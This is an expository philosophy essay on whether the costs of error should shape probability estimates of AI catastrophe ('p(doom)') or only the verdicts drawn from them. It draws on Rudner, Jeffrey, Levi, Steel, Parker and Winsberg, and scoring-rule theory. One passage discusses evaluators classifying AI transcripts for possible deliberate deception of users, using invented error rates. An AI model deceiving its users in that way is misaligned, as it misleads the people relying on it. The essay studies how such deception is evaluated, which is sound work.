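# Whether the costs of error shape probabilities of AI catastrophe or only the verdicts drawn from them

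## Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on inconclusive evidence. Since the late 1940s, philosophers of science have disputed whether this risk obliges scientists to make ethical judgments in their work, or whether those judgments can wait until somebody has to act on the findings. The dispute developed over drugs, vaccines and factory inspection. It applies equally to estimates of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, since those estimates rest on incomplete evidence and at least one way of getting them wrong would be very harmful.

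Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to release its new AI system. After reviewing the test results, an evaluator is 95 per cent sure that the system is safe, in the sense that its release will not lead to a disaster. Her credence in the claim "this system is safe" is 0.95, where a credence is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1 (or a range of such numbers). If she then writes "safe" on the release form, she goes further and accepts the claim, which means that she treats it as settled for the purpose at hand although it might be false. The word on the form is a verdict, a statement that presupposes acceptance. She could approve a dangerous system, in which case people may die, or reject a safe one, which would lose the laboratory money and deprive the public of any benefits. The error cost of either mistake is how bad it would be, ethically or practically.

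Many people who work on AI estimate the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. This number is informally called p(doom), though people define it differently and use different time spans. A p(doom) of 0.05 looks like a report of what the evidence supports, regardless of how terrible extinction would be. Two short papers from the 1950s, neither about AI, present the case against taking such a number at face value and the case for it.

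### The argument from the costs of error

Richard Rudner published *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. He begins by setting aside three arguments on his own side. People had said that having a science at all involves a value judgment, that scientists choose their problems by what they value, and that scientists are human beings whose likings colour everything they do. Defenders of neutral science had ready answers. The first two choices come before the procedures of science and form no part of them, and the third is a failing that good scientists try to keep small. Rudner thought these answers had some force, at least against arguments so frail. He wanted to find a value judgment inside the method itself, one that even a perfect scientist would have to make. His argument goes as follows:

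1. The scientist, as scientist, accepts or rejects hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, therefore, the scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of serious.
5. So the scientist, as scientist, makes value judgments.

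Rudner supports the fourth step with two cases from quality control. We ask for a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake would kill people. We ask for much less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Both cases use the same form of inference, from a sample to the whole batch, and differ only in how serious a mistake would be. Rudner held that the point is general, and remarked that it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

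Rudner used statistics to make a stricter version of the argument. A statistician who tests a hypothesis has to fix a significance level beforehand, and according to the textbook Rudner quotes, there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels of 5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent. He says loosely that whoever uses the 5 per cent level will be wrong once in twenty times over the long run. The level limits how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis (the default claim under test), but it doesn't determine what share of the accepted claims are false. Rudner's point still holds, because the data don't determine the level, so somebody has to choose it, and a natural way to choose is to ask which error would do more harm.

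The disputed premises are the first and fourth. Jeffrey attacked the first. Robert Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, attacked the fourth, which he thinks conflates how well the evidence confirms a hypothesis with whether the hypothesis is acceptable. Deciding whether a hypothesis is acceptable requires a standard, and adopting a standard is a kind of evaluation. But Audi objects that Rudner did not show that this evaluation must be moral, or that scientists make it afresh for each hypothesis with its practical consequences in view. They might have settled on a standard long before, on purely intellectual grounds. The objection is fair, but it is weaker in the drug case, where a standard that ignored the patients would strike most people as a bad one. A safety claim about an AI system resembles the drug case.

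### The acceptance threshold

Rudner gives no formula for "strong enough", but one follows from a rule of rational choice that Richard Jeffrey uses in his reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Under this rule, which he calls the Bayes criterion, a person should weight the value of each possible outcome by her credence that it will occur, add up the results for each available act, and choose the act with the highest total. Let p be the evaluator's credence that the system is safe, F the loss from accepting that claim if it is false, and M the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Let the loss from a correct decision be zero.

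| | The system is safe | The system is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "safe" | 0 | F |
| Reject "safe" | M | 0 |

If she accepts, she pays F with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If she rejects, she pays M with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. Accepting is the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore

p > F/(F + M).

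The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the credence above which she should accept. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so she doesn't need to estimate each one separately. Suppose her credence is 0.95 in two cases. In the first, wrongly calling the system safe would be 9 times as bad as wrongly holding it back. In the second, it would be 99 times as bad.

| F/M | Threshold | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Decision |
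|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.45M | 0.95M | Accept |
| 99 | 0.99 | 4.95M | 0.95M | Reject |

The evidence and the credence are the same in both rows. The verdict changes because the stakes rise, so the rows are a numerical example of Rudner's fourth premise.

The formula also gives a threshold for accepting "this system is not safe". At a ratio of 99 that threshold is 0.01, and the evaluator's credence in the claim is 0.05, so she should treat the system as dangerous while thinking it very probably safe. This is consistent, though someone who knows only how she acts could easily take her for a pessimist. Jeffrey gives a similar example from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates urges his friends to go on inquiring even if knowledge may be out of reach. If knowledge has a utility of 1,000, Jeffrey says, inquiry is rational even when the probability of success is as low as .001. Likewise, someone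 with a p(doom) of 0.05 and someone with a p(doom) of 0.5 may back the same precautions, so an observer cannot tell from the precautions alone which of them holds which number.

The formula becomes hard to use when an error would be extremely harmful. If a false acceptance would end in human extinction, one might set F at a million times M. The threshold is then about 0.999999, and no test of a complicated system is likely to support a probability that high. The difficulty is partly that the table has only two rows. A real laboratory can also run more tests or release the system to a few users first, and each of these options needs its own row.

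### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey agrees with Rudner that if scientists' job is to accept and reject hypotheses, they must make value judgments. But he denies that this is their job, because nobody can properly make those judgments for everyone who will use a hypothesis. In his view, the proper job of scientists is to assign probabilities to hypotheses on the evidence available at the time.

Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Inspectors test a sample, find it free of active virus, and arrive at some probability that the whole batch is good. Suppose a sample of ball bearings for roller skates gives the same probability that all the bearings are good. Rudner would accept the bearings and perhaps reject the vaccine, since a mistake about the vaccine is so much worse. Jeffrey points out that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify how the vaccine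 will be used. The batch might be for pet monkeys rather than the children a reader pictures, and a probability high enough for monkeys may not be high enough for children. In a table like the one above, with only the headings "accept" and "reject", one cannot fill in F and M without knowing which actions depend on the answer.

Jeffrey cites the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti in support. De Finetti held that a person in such cases chooses a definite action, which is different from accepting a hypothesis even if she would choose the same action knowing the hypothesis to be true. The evaluator who writes "safe" on the form is choosing to release this system to these users on this date, and her verdict does not apply to someone who wants to connect the same system to a power grid.

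A single, permanent acceptance of the vaccine hypothesis therefore cannot be right for everyone who relies on it, because a physician inoculating a child needs the hypothesis to be more probable than a veterinarian inoculating a monkey does. Jeffrey argues that always using the most demanding threshold would be wrong for everyone whose stakes are lower. The problem is worse for a law of nature, which bears on a great many choices with different costs of error. Jeffrey leaves the scientist two options. The scientist can give the physician and the veterinarian the same probability and let each of them decide, or can do the extra work of making a separate decision for each case.

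Suppose that a legislator, an insurer and a laboratory consult the same expert, who tells them that the probability of a disaster from some class of systems is 0.05. The legislator, who puts the ratio of costs at 99, treats the systems as unsafe and votes for restrictions. The laboratory puts the ratio at 9 and goes ahead. The insurer doesn't need a verdict, because an underwriter calculates the expected payout by multiplying 0.05 by the size of the insured loss. All three can use the same probability despite their different values, because it doesn't depend on those values. On this picture, two experts who disagree about p(doom) must disagree about the evidence, about their priors (the credences they held before they took that evidence into account) or about what counts as doom. How much they mind the prospect of extinction is irrelevant. The Jeffreyan view, as the term is used below, is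 that evidence can and should be turned into probabilities in this way, without reference to ethical or social values.

Jeffrey's reply is stronger for claims that inform many different decisions. He grants that in industrial quality control the context usually makes clear which action is being considered, even though the hypothesis does not mention it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* accordingly interprets him as protecting neutrality chiefly in fundamental science, and treats Rudner's result as sound for applied work. One company's decision to release one system to one set of users is close to quality control. A p(doom) used in parliamentary hearings, grant applications and career decisions is much closer to a law of nature in the one respect that matters to Jeffrey, the variety of choices it has to inform.

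The philosopher Gerhard Schurz extended Jeffrey's division of labour, as Tobias Henschen recounts in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*. In Schurz's example, seismologists put the probability that no major earthquake will strike in the next few days at 0.95. They could sound the all-clear, which would be categorical acceptance. Or they could tell citizens to leave their homes if they consider staying through an earthquake at least 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation, which Schurz calls hypothetical acceptance. (The formula above gives a break-even ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so his 20 is a rounding.) The scientists do the arithmetic and leave the value judgement to the citizens. An AI evaluator who is 0.95 confident that a system is safe could likewise report that this probability justifies release only for those who think a false "safe" less than 19 times as bad as a false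 "unsafe".

Jeffrey's scheme works only if there is a probability to hand over. He knew that many statisticians of his day thought there often was none, because nothing justified the priors needed to calculate it. For such cases Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax criterion, which is to choose the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey calls it the counsel of extreme pessimism, and his objection uses a theorem Wald had proved. Under weak restrictions, a minimax policy is the one a Bayesian would choose starting from the least favourable prior, and which prior is least favourable depends on what the chooser stands to lose. People with different values who follow the rule therefore act as though they held different beliefs about the world, each assuming whatever would be worst for them. Jeffrey finds this strange, because it treats nature as if it were sensitive to human likes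 and dislikes. He concedes that maximum caution is sometimes right and that nobody has an account of when it is.

The theorem matters for anyone who tries to infer a person's p(doom) from their conduct. A researcher may have no settled credence about AI catastrophe and simply guard against the worst. An observer who infers a probability from that conduct will attribute a high one to her, and how high it is will reflect what she fears to lose. In her case, the costs of error have shaped a probability that the observer constructed rather than one she held.

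### Whether stating a probability is already acceptance

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He noted that some empiricists already held that the scientist's task is only to determine how probable a hypothesis is, and that accepting it is a matter for the scientist as a member of society. He thought this objection was plausible only on the surface. He argued that to determine that the degree of confirmation is p is just to accept the hypothesis that it is p. His opponents had conceded that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, so he concluded that determining a probability requires them too.

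The rejoinder has some force when applied to p(doom). An expert who says 5 per cent has chosen it over 1 per cent and 20 per cent, although the evidence probably doesn't rule out either. She has second-order uncertainty, meaning that she is unsure which probability the evidence supports, but she has judged 5 well enough supported to state. If the evidence in fact supports 20, legislators who rely on her will do too little, and if it supports 1, they will waste money and hold back useful technology. Rudner would conclude that the relative badness of these two mistakes properly bears on which number she chooses.

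Jeffrey answers in one sentence that it is no more the scientist's business to accept hypotheses about degrees of confidence than to accept hypotheses of any other kind, and for the same reasons. He seems to be relying on a difference between having a degree of belief and believing something about that degree. A person can be fairly confident that the ice will hold without having any opinion on the proposition "my confidence is 0.8". Jeffrey treats the odds she would accept in a bet as a sign of her confidence, much as a column of mercury is a sign of temperature. This works quite well for credences, which are states of mind, but less well for reported probabilities, because somebody has to choose which number to state, and that number may differ from the credence. Later philosophers, including Heather Douglas, revived Rudner's rejoinder, warning of an endless regress of probabilities about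 probabilities.

Jeffrey does not claim victory here. He lists three difficulties for his own view and says that they are only some of them:

- It presupposes a satisfactory theory of probability as the degree to which given evidence confirms a hypothesis.
- Even with such a theory in hand, it would be very hard in practice to use it in the way he proposes.
- The account bears no resemblance to science as we know it. Books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a degree of confirmation beside each.

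Jeffrey places Rudner's rejoinder under the first of these difficulties and calls it one of the weightiest. He writes that the difficulties together may be fatal to the probabilistic view of science, but that they cannot rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses. So by his own account both views could be wrong, which people overlook when they cite him as having shown that scientists can simply report the odds.

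In a footnote to this passage, Jeffrey concedes more than he does in the main text. Rudolf Carnap had tried to build a logic of confirmation in which the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis is a matter of logic, like the validity of a proof. If he had succeeded, one could calculate that degree without having to accept a factual hypothesis about it. Jeffrey points out that the difficulty may return in the choice of a confirmation function, the rule that takes evidence and a hypothesis and yields a number. Many such functions are possible, and Carnap himself describes the choice among them as a practical decision.

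A small calculation in the style of Carnap's system shows how much a probability can depend on the choice of confirmation function. Suppose that laboratories have released ten systems of some kind without a disaster and that there is no other evidence. One family of confirmation functions starts from an even split between "disaster" and "no disaster" and has a parameter, λ, that sets how much evidence it takes to move away from that split. After ten releases without a disaster, the probability that the eleventh brings one is (λ/2)/(10 + λ). This is 1/12, or about 8 per cent, if λ is 2, and 10/30, or about 33 per cent, if λ is 20. The record does not determine which λ to use. Rudner made a related point in his own paper, citing Carnap's admission that choosing a language for science is a practical matter and W. V. Quine's argument that no sharp line divides such choices from ordinary scientific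 hypotheses. Still, a practical decision need not be an ethical one. One could choose λ for simplicity, or for how well it did in other fields, and Jeffrey's footnote does not settle whether the costs of error should influence the choice.

In later work Jeffrey largely stopped waiting for the theory that his first difficulty calls for. His *Preface* (1992) to a collection of his essays, in which he reprinted the 1956 paper essentially unchanged, describes a "radical probabilism" that takes probability judgments as basic and uses the logic of probability to test whether a person's judgments fit together, not to supply them. That makes Carnap's problem somewhat less pressing. But if the numbers come from judgment, two coherent people can look at the same record and state very different values of p(doom), with no rule for determining which of them has erred. It also becomes harder to check from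 outside whether a fear or a hope has influenced the judgment.

### Levi's third position

In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), a reprint of a 1960 paper, Isaac Levi separates two assumptions about the scientist: that one of her main goals is to accept or reject hypotheses, and that the rules of scientific inference forbid her to let her own attitudes and values influence that decision. Rudner keeps the first assumption and drops the second, while Jeffrey does the reverse. Audi quotes a line that compares Jeffrey's way out to "crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". Levi thought both assumptions could be kept, and he set out to defend them together.

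Levi first separates acceptance from action. Rudner's argument depends on the idea that accepting a hypothesis commits one to acting on it, since otherwise a mistaken acceptance would harm no one. Levi's 1962 paper *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* calls this the behavioural view and rejects it. He holds that deciding what to believe and deciding how to act are separate problems, even when the same statistical procedures serve for both. Audi illustrates the difference with Rudner's drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, yet intend to test it further and reasonably oppose its general use. She might still take it herself if her life depended on it.

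Accepting a hypothesis still requires a minimum probability, and Levi has to say where that minimum comes from if not from ethics. In 1960 he mainly argued that the need for a minimum does not show that the investigator's values determine it. He held that a scientist who has committed herself to the canons of inference need make no further value judgments, but he left open whether those canons fix the same minimum for every investigator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the canons to be community standards, such as the convention of rejecting a hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, and points out that value judgments may then be implicit in how the community set the standard. If that is all there is to Levi's position, Rudner's argument still holds, but it applies to the profession rather than to the individual scientist.

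Levi developed a fuller theory in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). As Teddy Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, it treats acceptance as a decision with purely cognitive gains and losses. The inquirer wants both to avoid error and to gain information, and these aims conflict because the safest answer to any question is to say nothing. She first lists the k possible answers that interest her. She then picks an index of boldness, b, between 0 and 1, which expresses how much risk of error she will run for the sake of information. She rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k and accepts that the truth lies among the rest.

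Suppose the question of what AI will do to humanity this century has four possible answers, with these invented credences: extinction (0.05), a lasting catastrophe short of extinction (0.12), serious but recoverable harm (0.33), and no serious harm (0.50). With b at 0.4, the cut-off is 0.4/4 = 0.10, so the inquirer rejects extinction and accepts that one of the other three answers is true. With b at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.025, so she rejects nothing and suspends judgment. How bad extinction would be is not an input to the procedure. Seidenfeld notes that high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance under this rule. At b = 0, the inquirer accepts nothing informative, however probable it is. At b = 1, she may accept an answer only slightly more probable than 1/k, provided that all its rivals are below 1/k.

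Levi's account is attractive as a description of how a physicist might settle a question with no practical upshot, but it creates a difficulty when applied to AI catastrophe. In his mature view, as Seidenfeld presents it, an agent's full beliefs fix what counts as a serious possibility in all her decisions, including practical ones. The inquirer who rejected extinction at b = 0.4 would then give it no weight when she votes on safety rules, although her credence in it was 0.05 a moment earlier. Levi held that even full beliefs are open to correction, but she could not correct this one after extinction. If accepting a claim has that effect on her practical decisions, it is hard to see why the victims of a mistake should have no bearing on how bold she is. She can avoid the difficulty by keeping her boldness near zero on questions of this kind, in which case she accepts nothing and reports her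 credences, as Jeffrey recommended. Or she can return to the looser tie between acceptance and action that Levi defended in 1960.

### How scientists ought to proceed, and how they do

All three philosophers write about "the scientist" in the present tense, which makes their claims easy to mistake for descriptions of what working scientists do. Rudner offers what he calls a rational reconstruction of scientific method, an account of what the method involves when properly spelled out. Whether actual scientists make a value judgment at a particular point is a separate question for the sociology and psychology of science, and he says that it "cannot be settled from the armchair". Jeffrey, too, is writing about the scientist's proper role, and one difficulty he lists is that real science looks nothing like his account.

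How people ought to arrive at probabilities and verdicts is a normative question, and how they actually do is a descriptive one. The encyclopedia adds a third question by separating the ideal that scientists should keep social and moral values out of their reasoning from the thesis that they can, at least in principle. An ideal that nobody could even approach would be a poor guide. But an ideal isn't refuted because people often fall short of it, and we can't conclude that people live up to it just because they could.

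Whether the costs of error should influence an expert's p(doom) and whether they do are separate questions. An expert may agree with Jeffrey's paper and still report 20 per cent where her evidence supports 5, because the prospect frightens her. Another may report 1 per cent because he works for an AI laboratory and a larger number would be awkward. Neither case counts against Jeffrey's account of what they should have done. An expert might also agree with Rudner that the costs of error ought to influence the number, yet report her credence unadjusted because adjusting it did not occur to her. Rudner warned that making such value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leaves an essential part of scientific method out of control.

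Answering the descriptive question would require keeping the evidence about a hazard fixed, changing only how bad it would be to be wrong, and seeing whether people's verdicts, probabilities or both change. If only the verdicts change, people are keeping the costs of error out of their probabilities, roughly as Jeffrey wished. If the probabilities change as well, the costs of error, or feelings about them, are influencing the estimates, and a legislator or insurer who treats a stated p(doom) as a neutral input is also adopting some of the speaker's values. That would still not show that Rudner was right about method, since people can change their estimates out of dread, or for the sake of an audience, without weighing one error against the other.

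## Philosophical arguments that values enter the probability itself

An expert who inflates a probability out of dread merely falls short of Jeffrey's standard. Some philosophers make the more troubling claim that even an expert who tries only to follow the evidence may have to rely on ethical or social values to arrive at a probability. If they are right, she could not keep those values out of the number however careful she was.

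Values influence every probability by shaping which questions people study, but Rudner had already set that influence aside. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker points out in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* that defenders of the Jeffreyan view would no doubt grant it, because their claim concerns only how people estimate a probability once the evidence is in. A foundation that pays for research on deceptive AI systems rather than on AI and unemployment changes what evidence exists, and Jeffrey does not object to that. He would object to a researcher who treats a test result as stronger evidence of deception because deception would be so harmful. An argument against his view therefore has to show that values alter how much a given piece of evidence changes the probability.

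### Ambiguous results and missing priors

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument from the final verdict to the choices scientists make before reaching it. In *Values and evidence*, Parker and Winsberg (2017) retell her example of a study of whether a chemical causes cancer. Some tumours are hard to classify as malignant or benign. A researcher who counts all the doubtful ones as malignant makes the study less likely to clear a dangerous chemical and more likely to condemn a harmless one. Douglas thinks the researcher may justify this choice by saying that clearing a carcinogen would be worse, provided that three conditions hold. It must be quite uncertain which classification would give the most accurate results, the options must differ in the errors they tend to produce, and some of those errors must be foreseeably worse than others.

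People who test AI systems face similar choices. When they read transcripts for signs of deception, they will find some in which the system may have misled its user on purpose or may just have been confused. Counting the doubtful ones as deception makes the test more sensitive but also makes false alarms more likely.

A Bayesian, who revises credences by the rules of probability, has a good answer to this. The evaluator may count the doubtful transcripts either way, as long as she accounts for her method's error rates when she interprets the result. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the system is deceptive, and that the two ways of counting have these invented error rates.

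| Doubtful transcripts count as | Chance of an alarming result if the system is deceptive | Chance of an alarming result if it is honest | Credence in deception after an alarming result | Credence in deception after a reassuring result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Confusion | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

An alarm from the more sensitive method raises her credence less than an alarm from the other method would, and an all-clear lowers it more. With either method, the average of her possible credences after the test, weighted by the probability of each result, is exactly 0.5, so she can't expect either one to raise or lower her credence overall. Her fear of missing a deceptive system has determined which evidence she will have, much as a funder's priorities do, but not how she weighs it.

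This correction depends on knowing the error rates. To measure them, the evaluator would need transcripts from systems whose honesty she had established in some other way, and it is hard to see where she would get many of those. Without them, she can only make vague estimates of the rates.

Steel (2015), in *Acceptance, values, and probability*, argues from this vagueness. Real people often lack the precise degrees of belief that a Bayesian calculation needs, so they have to decide how to represent what they think, usually by adopting a standard distribution. Steel holds that scientists accept or reject the probabilities in such an analysis, and that the argument from inductive risk therefore applies to them. Suppose an expert thinks that the probability of an AI catastrophe lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent and can't be more precise. If she spreads her confidence evenly over that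 range, the average is about 5 per cent. If she spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the stretch from 0.1 to 1 gets as much weight as the stretch from 1 to 10, the average is about 2 per cent. Her evidence doesn't favour either distribution, and on Steel's account she may legitimately consider which error would do more harm. If she worried mainly about complacency, she would pick the first, which gives the higher probability.

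The argument shows that values can enter here, but not that they must. The expert might follow a convention or use whichever distribution has worked better for other rare disasters. Nor do values have to settle the choice among confirmation functions that troubled Jeffrey in his footnote on Carnap. The expert might also refuse to choose and keep the whole range. That would be honest, but it wouldn't help a legislator who treats a system as unsafe whenever the probability of disaster exceeds 1 per cent.

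Steel's argument also depends on what a credence is. If a person simply finds herself holding a credence, she makes no choice that considerations about harm could guide. Parker and Winsberg side with Steel. They observe that scientists who carry out explicit Bayesian analyses get their inputs by working out at length what the available information implies, rather than by looking inward or imagining bets. These scientists recognise that their own degrees of belief may be unwarranted, and they use whatever aids to reasoning they have to find better-supported probabilities. An expert who gives an on-the-spot estimate of AI catastrophe is probably reporting a degree of belief she already has. Steel's argument applies instead to an expert who constructs her estimate by filling in a spreadsheet of conditional probabilities.

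### Models that stand in for knowledge

Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg extended the dispute to climate science, where scientists need computer models to assign probabilities. Parker reconstructs Winsberg's later version of the argument as follows. Scientists derive the probability of a given amount of warming from the spread of projections that current models produce. This spread depends on choices that modellers made over several decades, such as which physical process to add next. Social values often settled these choices when purely scientific considerations did not. For example, modellers have cared more about surface temperature and drought than about the height of a pressure surface in the upper air, because temperature and drought affect people's lives. Nobody can now correct for these choices, since many of the people who made them have moved on and the effect of each choice depends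 on all the others.

Parker objects that when science did not settle a choice, Winsberg concludes too quickly that social values did. A team may add one process rather than another because it already has the computer code, because its members are experts on that process, or because a leading group has included it and everybody now expects it. These reasons are practical rather than ethical, and Winsberg himself says that the motives behind most past choices are hidden. So social values might have had much less influence than he suggests. Parker accepts that this does not refute him, because the final probability depends on values even if only some of the choices do.

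In their joint paper, Parker and Winsberg give a more careful version. Let H be a hypothesis, e a new piece of evidence, and B everything else the scientist knows. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should assign:

p(H | e & B) = p(H | B) × p(e | H & B) / p(e | B).

The argument then runs as follows.

1. For a complicated system she can't compute this. B contains too much, she does not see everything it implies, and her computers are too slow.
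2. She therefore computes p(H | e & B′). B′ leaves out some of B and replaces other parts of it with a model that a computer can run.
3. The model misrepresents the system in ways she knows about and in others she doesn't. Modellers tolerate a distortion if it does little damage to the results they care about most.
4. Which results they care about most depends partly on social values.
5. With other values they would have built a different model, and the same scientist with the same B and the same e would have arrived at a different probability.

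The last step distinguishes this argument from the truism that people study what interests them, because the probability varies with the values of those who built the model even when B and e stay fixed. The argument's most elaborate example is a British project that published climate projections for the United Kingdom in 2009. Its scientists assigned prior distributions to a climate model's uncertain parameters, revised them according to how well the model reproduced past data, and used the result to weight its projections for the rest of the century. Every stage used Bayesian reasoning, and the model stood in for a full statement of what climate scientists know.

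A Bayesian will want to correct for the model's distortions, just as the evaluator corrected for her way of counting transcripts. Parker and Winsberg reply that this is hard to do. A weather or climate model combines the work of many specialists, and later parts often compensate for errors in earlier ones, so improving one component can make the whole model perform worse. Agreement between several models doesn't show that they are free of distortion, because their builders may have had the same priorities and made the same simplifications. The distortions also can't be assumed negligible for the question at hand, because scientists regularly use one model for many questions, including some that its builders cared little about.

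Unlike wishful thinking, this influence has no particular direction. If German meteorologists decide to simulate German rainfall accurately, that doesn't make their probability of rain in Hamburg tomorrow too high or too low. The harm tends to fall on people whose concerns nobody prioritized. Parker and Winsberg imagine African countries that depend on forecasts from European and North American models whose builders did not treat African rainfall as important. Farmers there would get less reliable probabilities and respond more slowly to floods and droughts.

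Parker also objects that Winsberg concentrates on precise probabilities, which she thinks climate scientists should not state. They would need to know a great deal to defend 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, mostly uses a few terms that stand for broad ranges. In its fifth assessment, all the model projections for two of the higher emission scenarios showed more than 2 °C of warming by 2100, but the panel called such warming only "likely", which means a probability above 66 per cent. If 96 per cent of the projections had shown it, the panel would probably have used the same word. Differences between models, and between the values behind them, often disappear inside such wide ranges. The joint paper accepts that ranges reduce the influence of values but questions whether they remove it, because scientists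 have to judge how wrong their models might be, and they base that judgment partly on work with the same models.

No simulation of the arrival of advanced AI compares with a climate model, and most estimates of AI catastrophe rest on argued scenarios. Like a climate model, a scenario stands in for background knowledge. Someone who breaks the path to catastrophe into a handful of steps, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has done, uses a B′ that includes a few considerations and omits many others. Researchers who worry about AI systems that seek power have worked out that path in detail, but may accept a crude treatment of how courts, insurers or armies would respond. Parker and Winsberg extend their argument to experts who give probabilities from judgment alone, since, they say, experience with particular models shapes what an expert finds plausible. Years of thinking about one scenario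 presumably have a similar effect.

Their claim that correction is infeasible is less convincing for scenarios. A reader can see every step of a written argument, add or remove one, and recalculate in an afternoon, which no one can do with a climate model. However, the influence of priorities on the result may be more predictable in direction for scenarios than for weather models. Weather modellers prioritise a quantity, such as rainfall, that can turn out high or low. People who study AI risk prioritise one outcome, catastrophe, and look for ways it could happen. An analyst with ten detailed routes to disaster and two vague ideas about how people might prevent it will probably arrive at a higher number than one who began by collecting safeguards, even if both weigh the evidence honestly. An observer who knew only what each had set out to study could reasonably guess whose number was higher.

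Coarse ranges would also help some users here. An expert who says "between 1 and 10 per cent" gives enough guidance to the legislator and the laboratory in the earlier example, whose thresholds for treating a system as unsafe are 1 and 10 per cent. Someone whose threshold is 5 per cent could not tell from that range whether to treat the system as unsafe.

### The penalty for an inaccurate credence

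A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which strongly influences the result when there is little evidence. Some philosophers have therefore asked which prior a person should choose if she cared only about the accuracy of her credences. To answer this, they need an accuracy measure, a rule that penalises a credence more the further it is from the truth.

The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier described in 1950 and meteorologists used to grade weather forecasts. It counts truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that value and the credence. For a credence c in a catastrophe, the penalty is (1 − c)² if the catastrophe happens and c² if it does not. If c is 0.05, the penalties are 0.9025 and 0.0025 respectively.

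Suppose that her credence is p and she wonders whether she would do better with some other number c. The penalty she should expect is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right does not depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals p, so her own credence minimises the expected penalty. If p is 0.05, her expected penalty is 0.0475 at her own credence, 0.0491 at 0.01 and 0.07 at 0.20. Measures with this property are called strictly proper. The plain distance, without the square, is not strictly proper, because someone with a credence of 0.05 would expect the smallest penalty from a credence of 0.

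This partly supports Jeffrey. A person who wants to be accurate by a strictly proper measure has no reason to move away from her credence, however much she fears a catastrophe. Adding an ethical weight directly would break this property. Suppose she counts inaccuracy as 10 times worse if the catastrophe happens, so that the penalty in that case is 10(1 − c)². If her credence is 0.05, she would then minimize her expected penalty by moving to about 0.34, an almost sevenfold increase due to moral concern rather than new evidence.

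Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, presents an argument from Graham Oddie and James Joyce against such measures. If a person learns that the objective chance of an event is exactly p, rationality requires her to have credence p. But if another credence scored at least as well on her accuracy measure, she could abandon p while knowing that it was the true chance. Most people would agree that she may not do this. The argument seems right for someone who already has a credence that fits her evidence, but it does not show how she should have chosen her credence before she had any evidence.

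### Priors and attitudes to epistemic risk

William James wrote in 1896 that we have two separate duties in forming beliefs, to know the truth and to avoid error. A credence near 0 or 1 will be either very accurate or very inaccurate, while one near the middle avoids both extremes. In *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, Boris Babic uses this contrast to define a credence's riskiness by how much its accuracy depends on how things turn out. Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.5 has no risk because its penalty is 0.25 either way. A credence of 0.05 has considerable risk because its penalty is 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does.

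Babic measures the risk by the area between the two penalty curves, starting from the credence at which they cross. For the Brier score this is (p − 0.5)², which is 0.2025 when p is 0.05. Adding the expected penalty of 0.0475 gives 0.25, and the total is the same for every other credence. Babic proves that risk and expected penalty add up to a constant for strictly proper measures in general, so the more accurate a person expects to be, the more epistemic risk she runs.

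Someone who has no information and wants to run no epistemic risk will pick the prior at which the two penalties are equal. That prior depends on the measure. The table compares three strictly proper measures: the Brier score, an asymmetric measure that Babic takes from Joyce, and the Brier score with a fixed extra penalty of 0.2 if the catastrophe happens.

| Measure | Penalty if the catastrophe happens | Penalty if it does not | Prior without epistemic risk |
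|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − c)² | c² | 0.50 |
| Joyce's asymmetric measure | (1 − c)³ | c²(3 − 2c)/2 | 0.42 |
| Brier score with surcharge | (1 − c)² + 0.2 | c² | 0.60 |

People who agree that they have no evidence could thus start from different probabilities because they feel differently about error. But a particular aversion to underestimating the danger need not lead to a higher p(doom). Under Joyce's measure, the penalty for being certain that there will be no catastrophe is 1 if there is one, while the penalty for being certain of a catastrophe is only 0.5 if there is none. Yet the prior for a catastrophe falls to 0.42. At a credence of 0.5, the penalty is 0.125 if the catastrophe happens and 0.25 if it doesn't, so a person who wants the penalties to be equal has to lower her credence.

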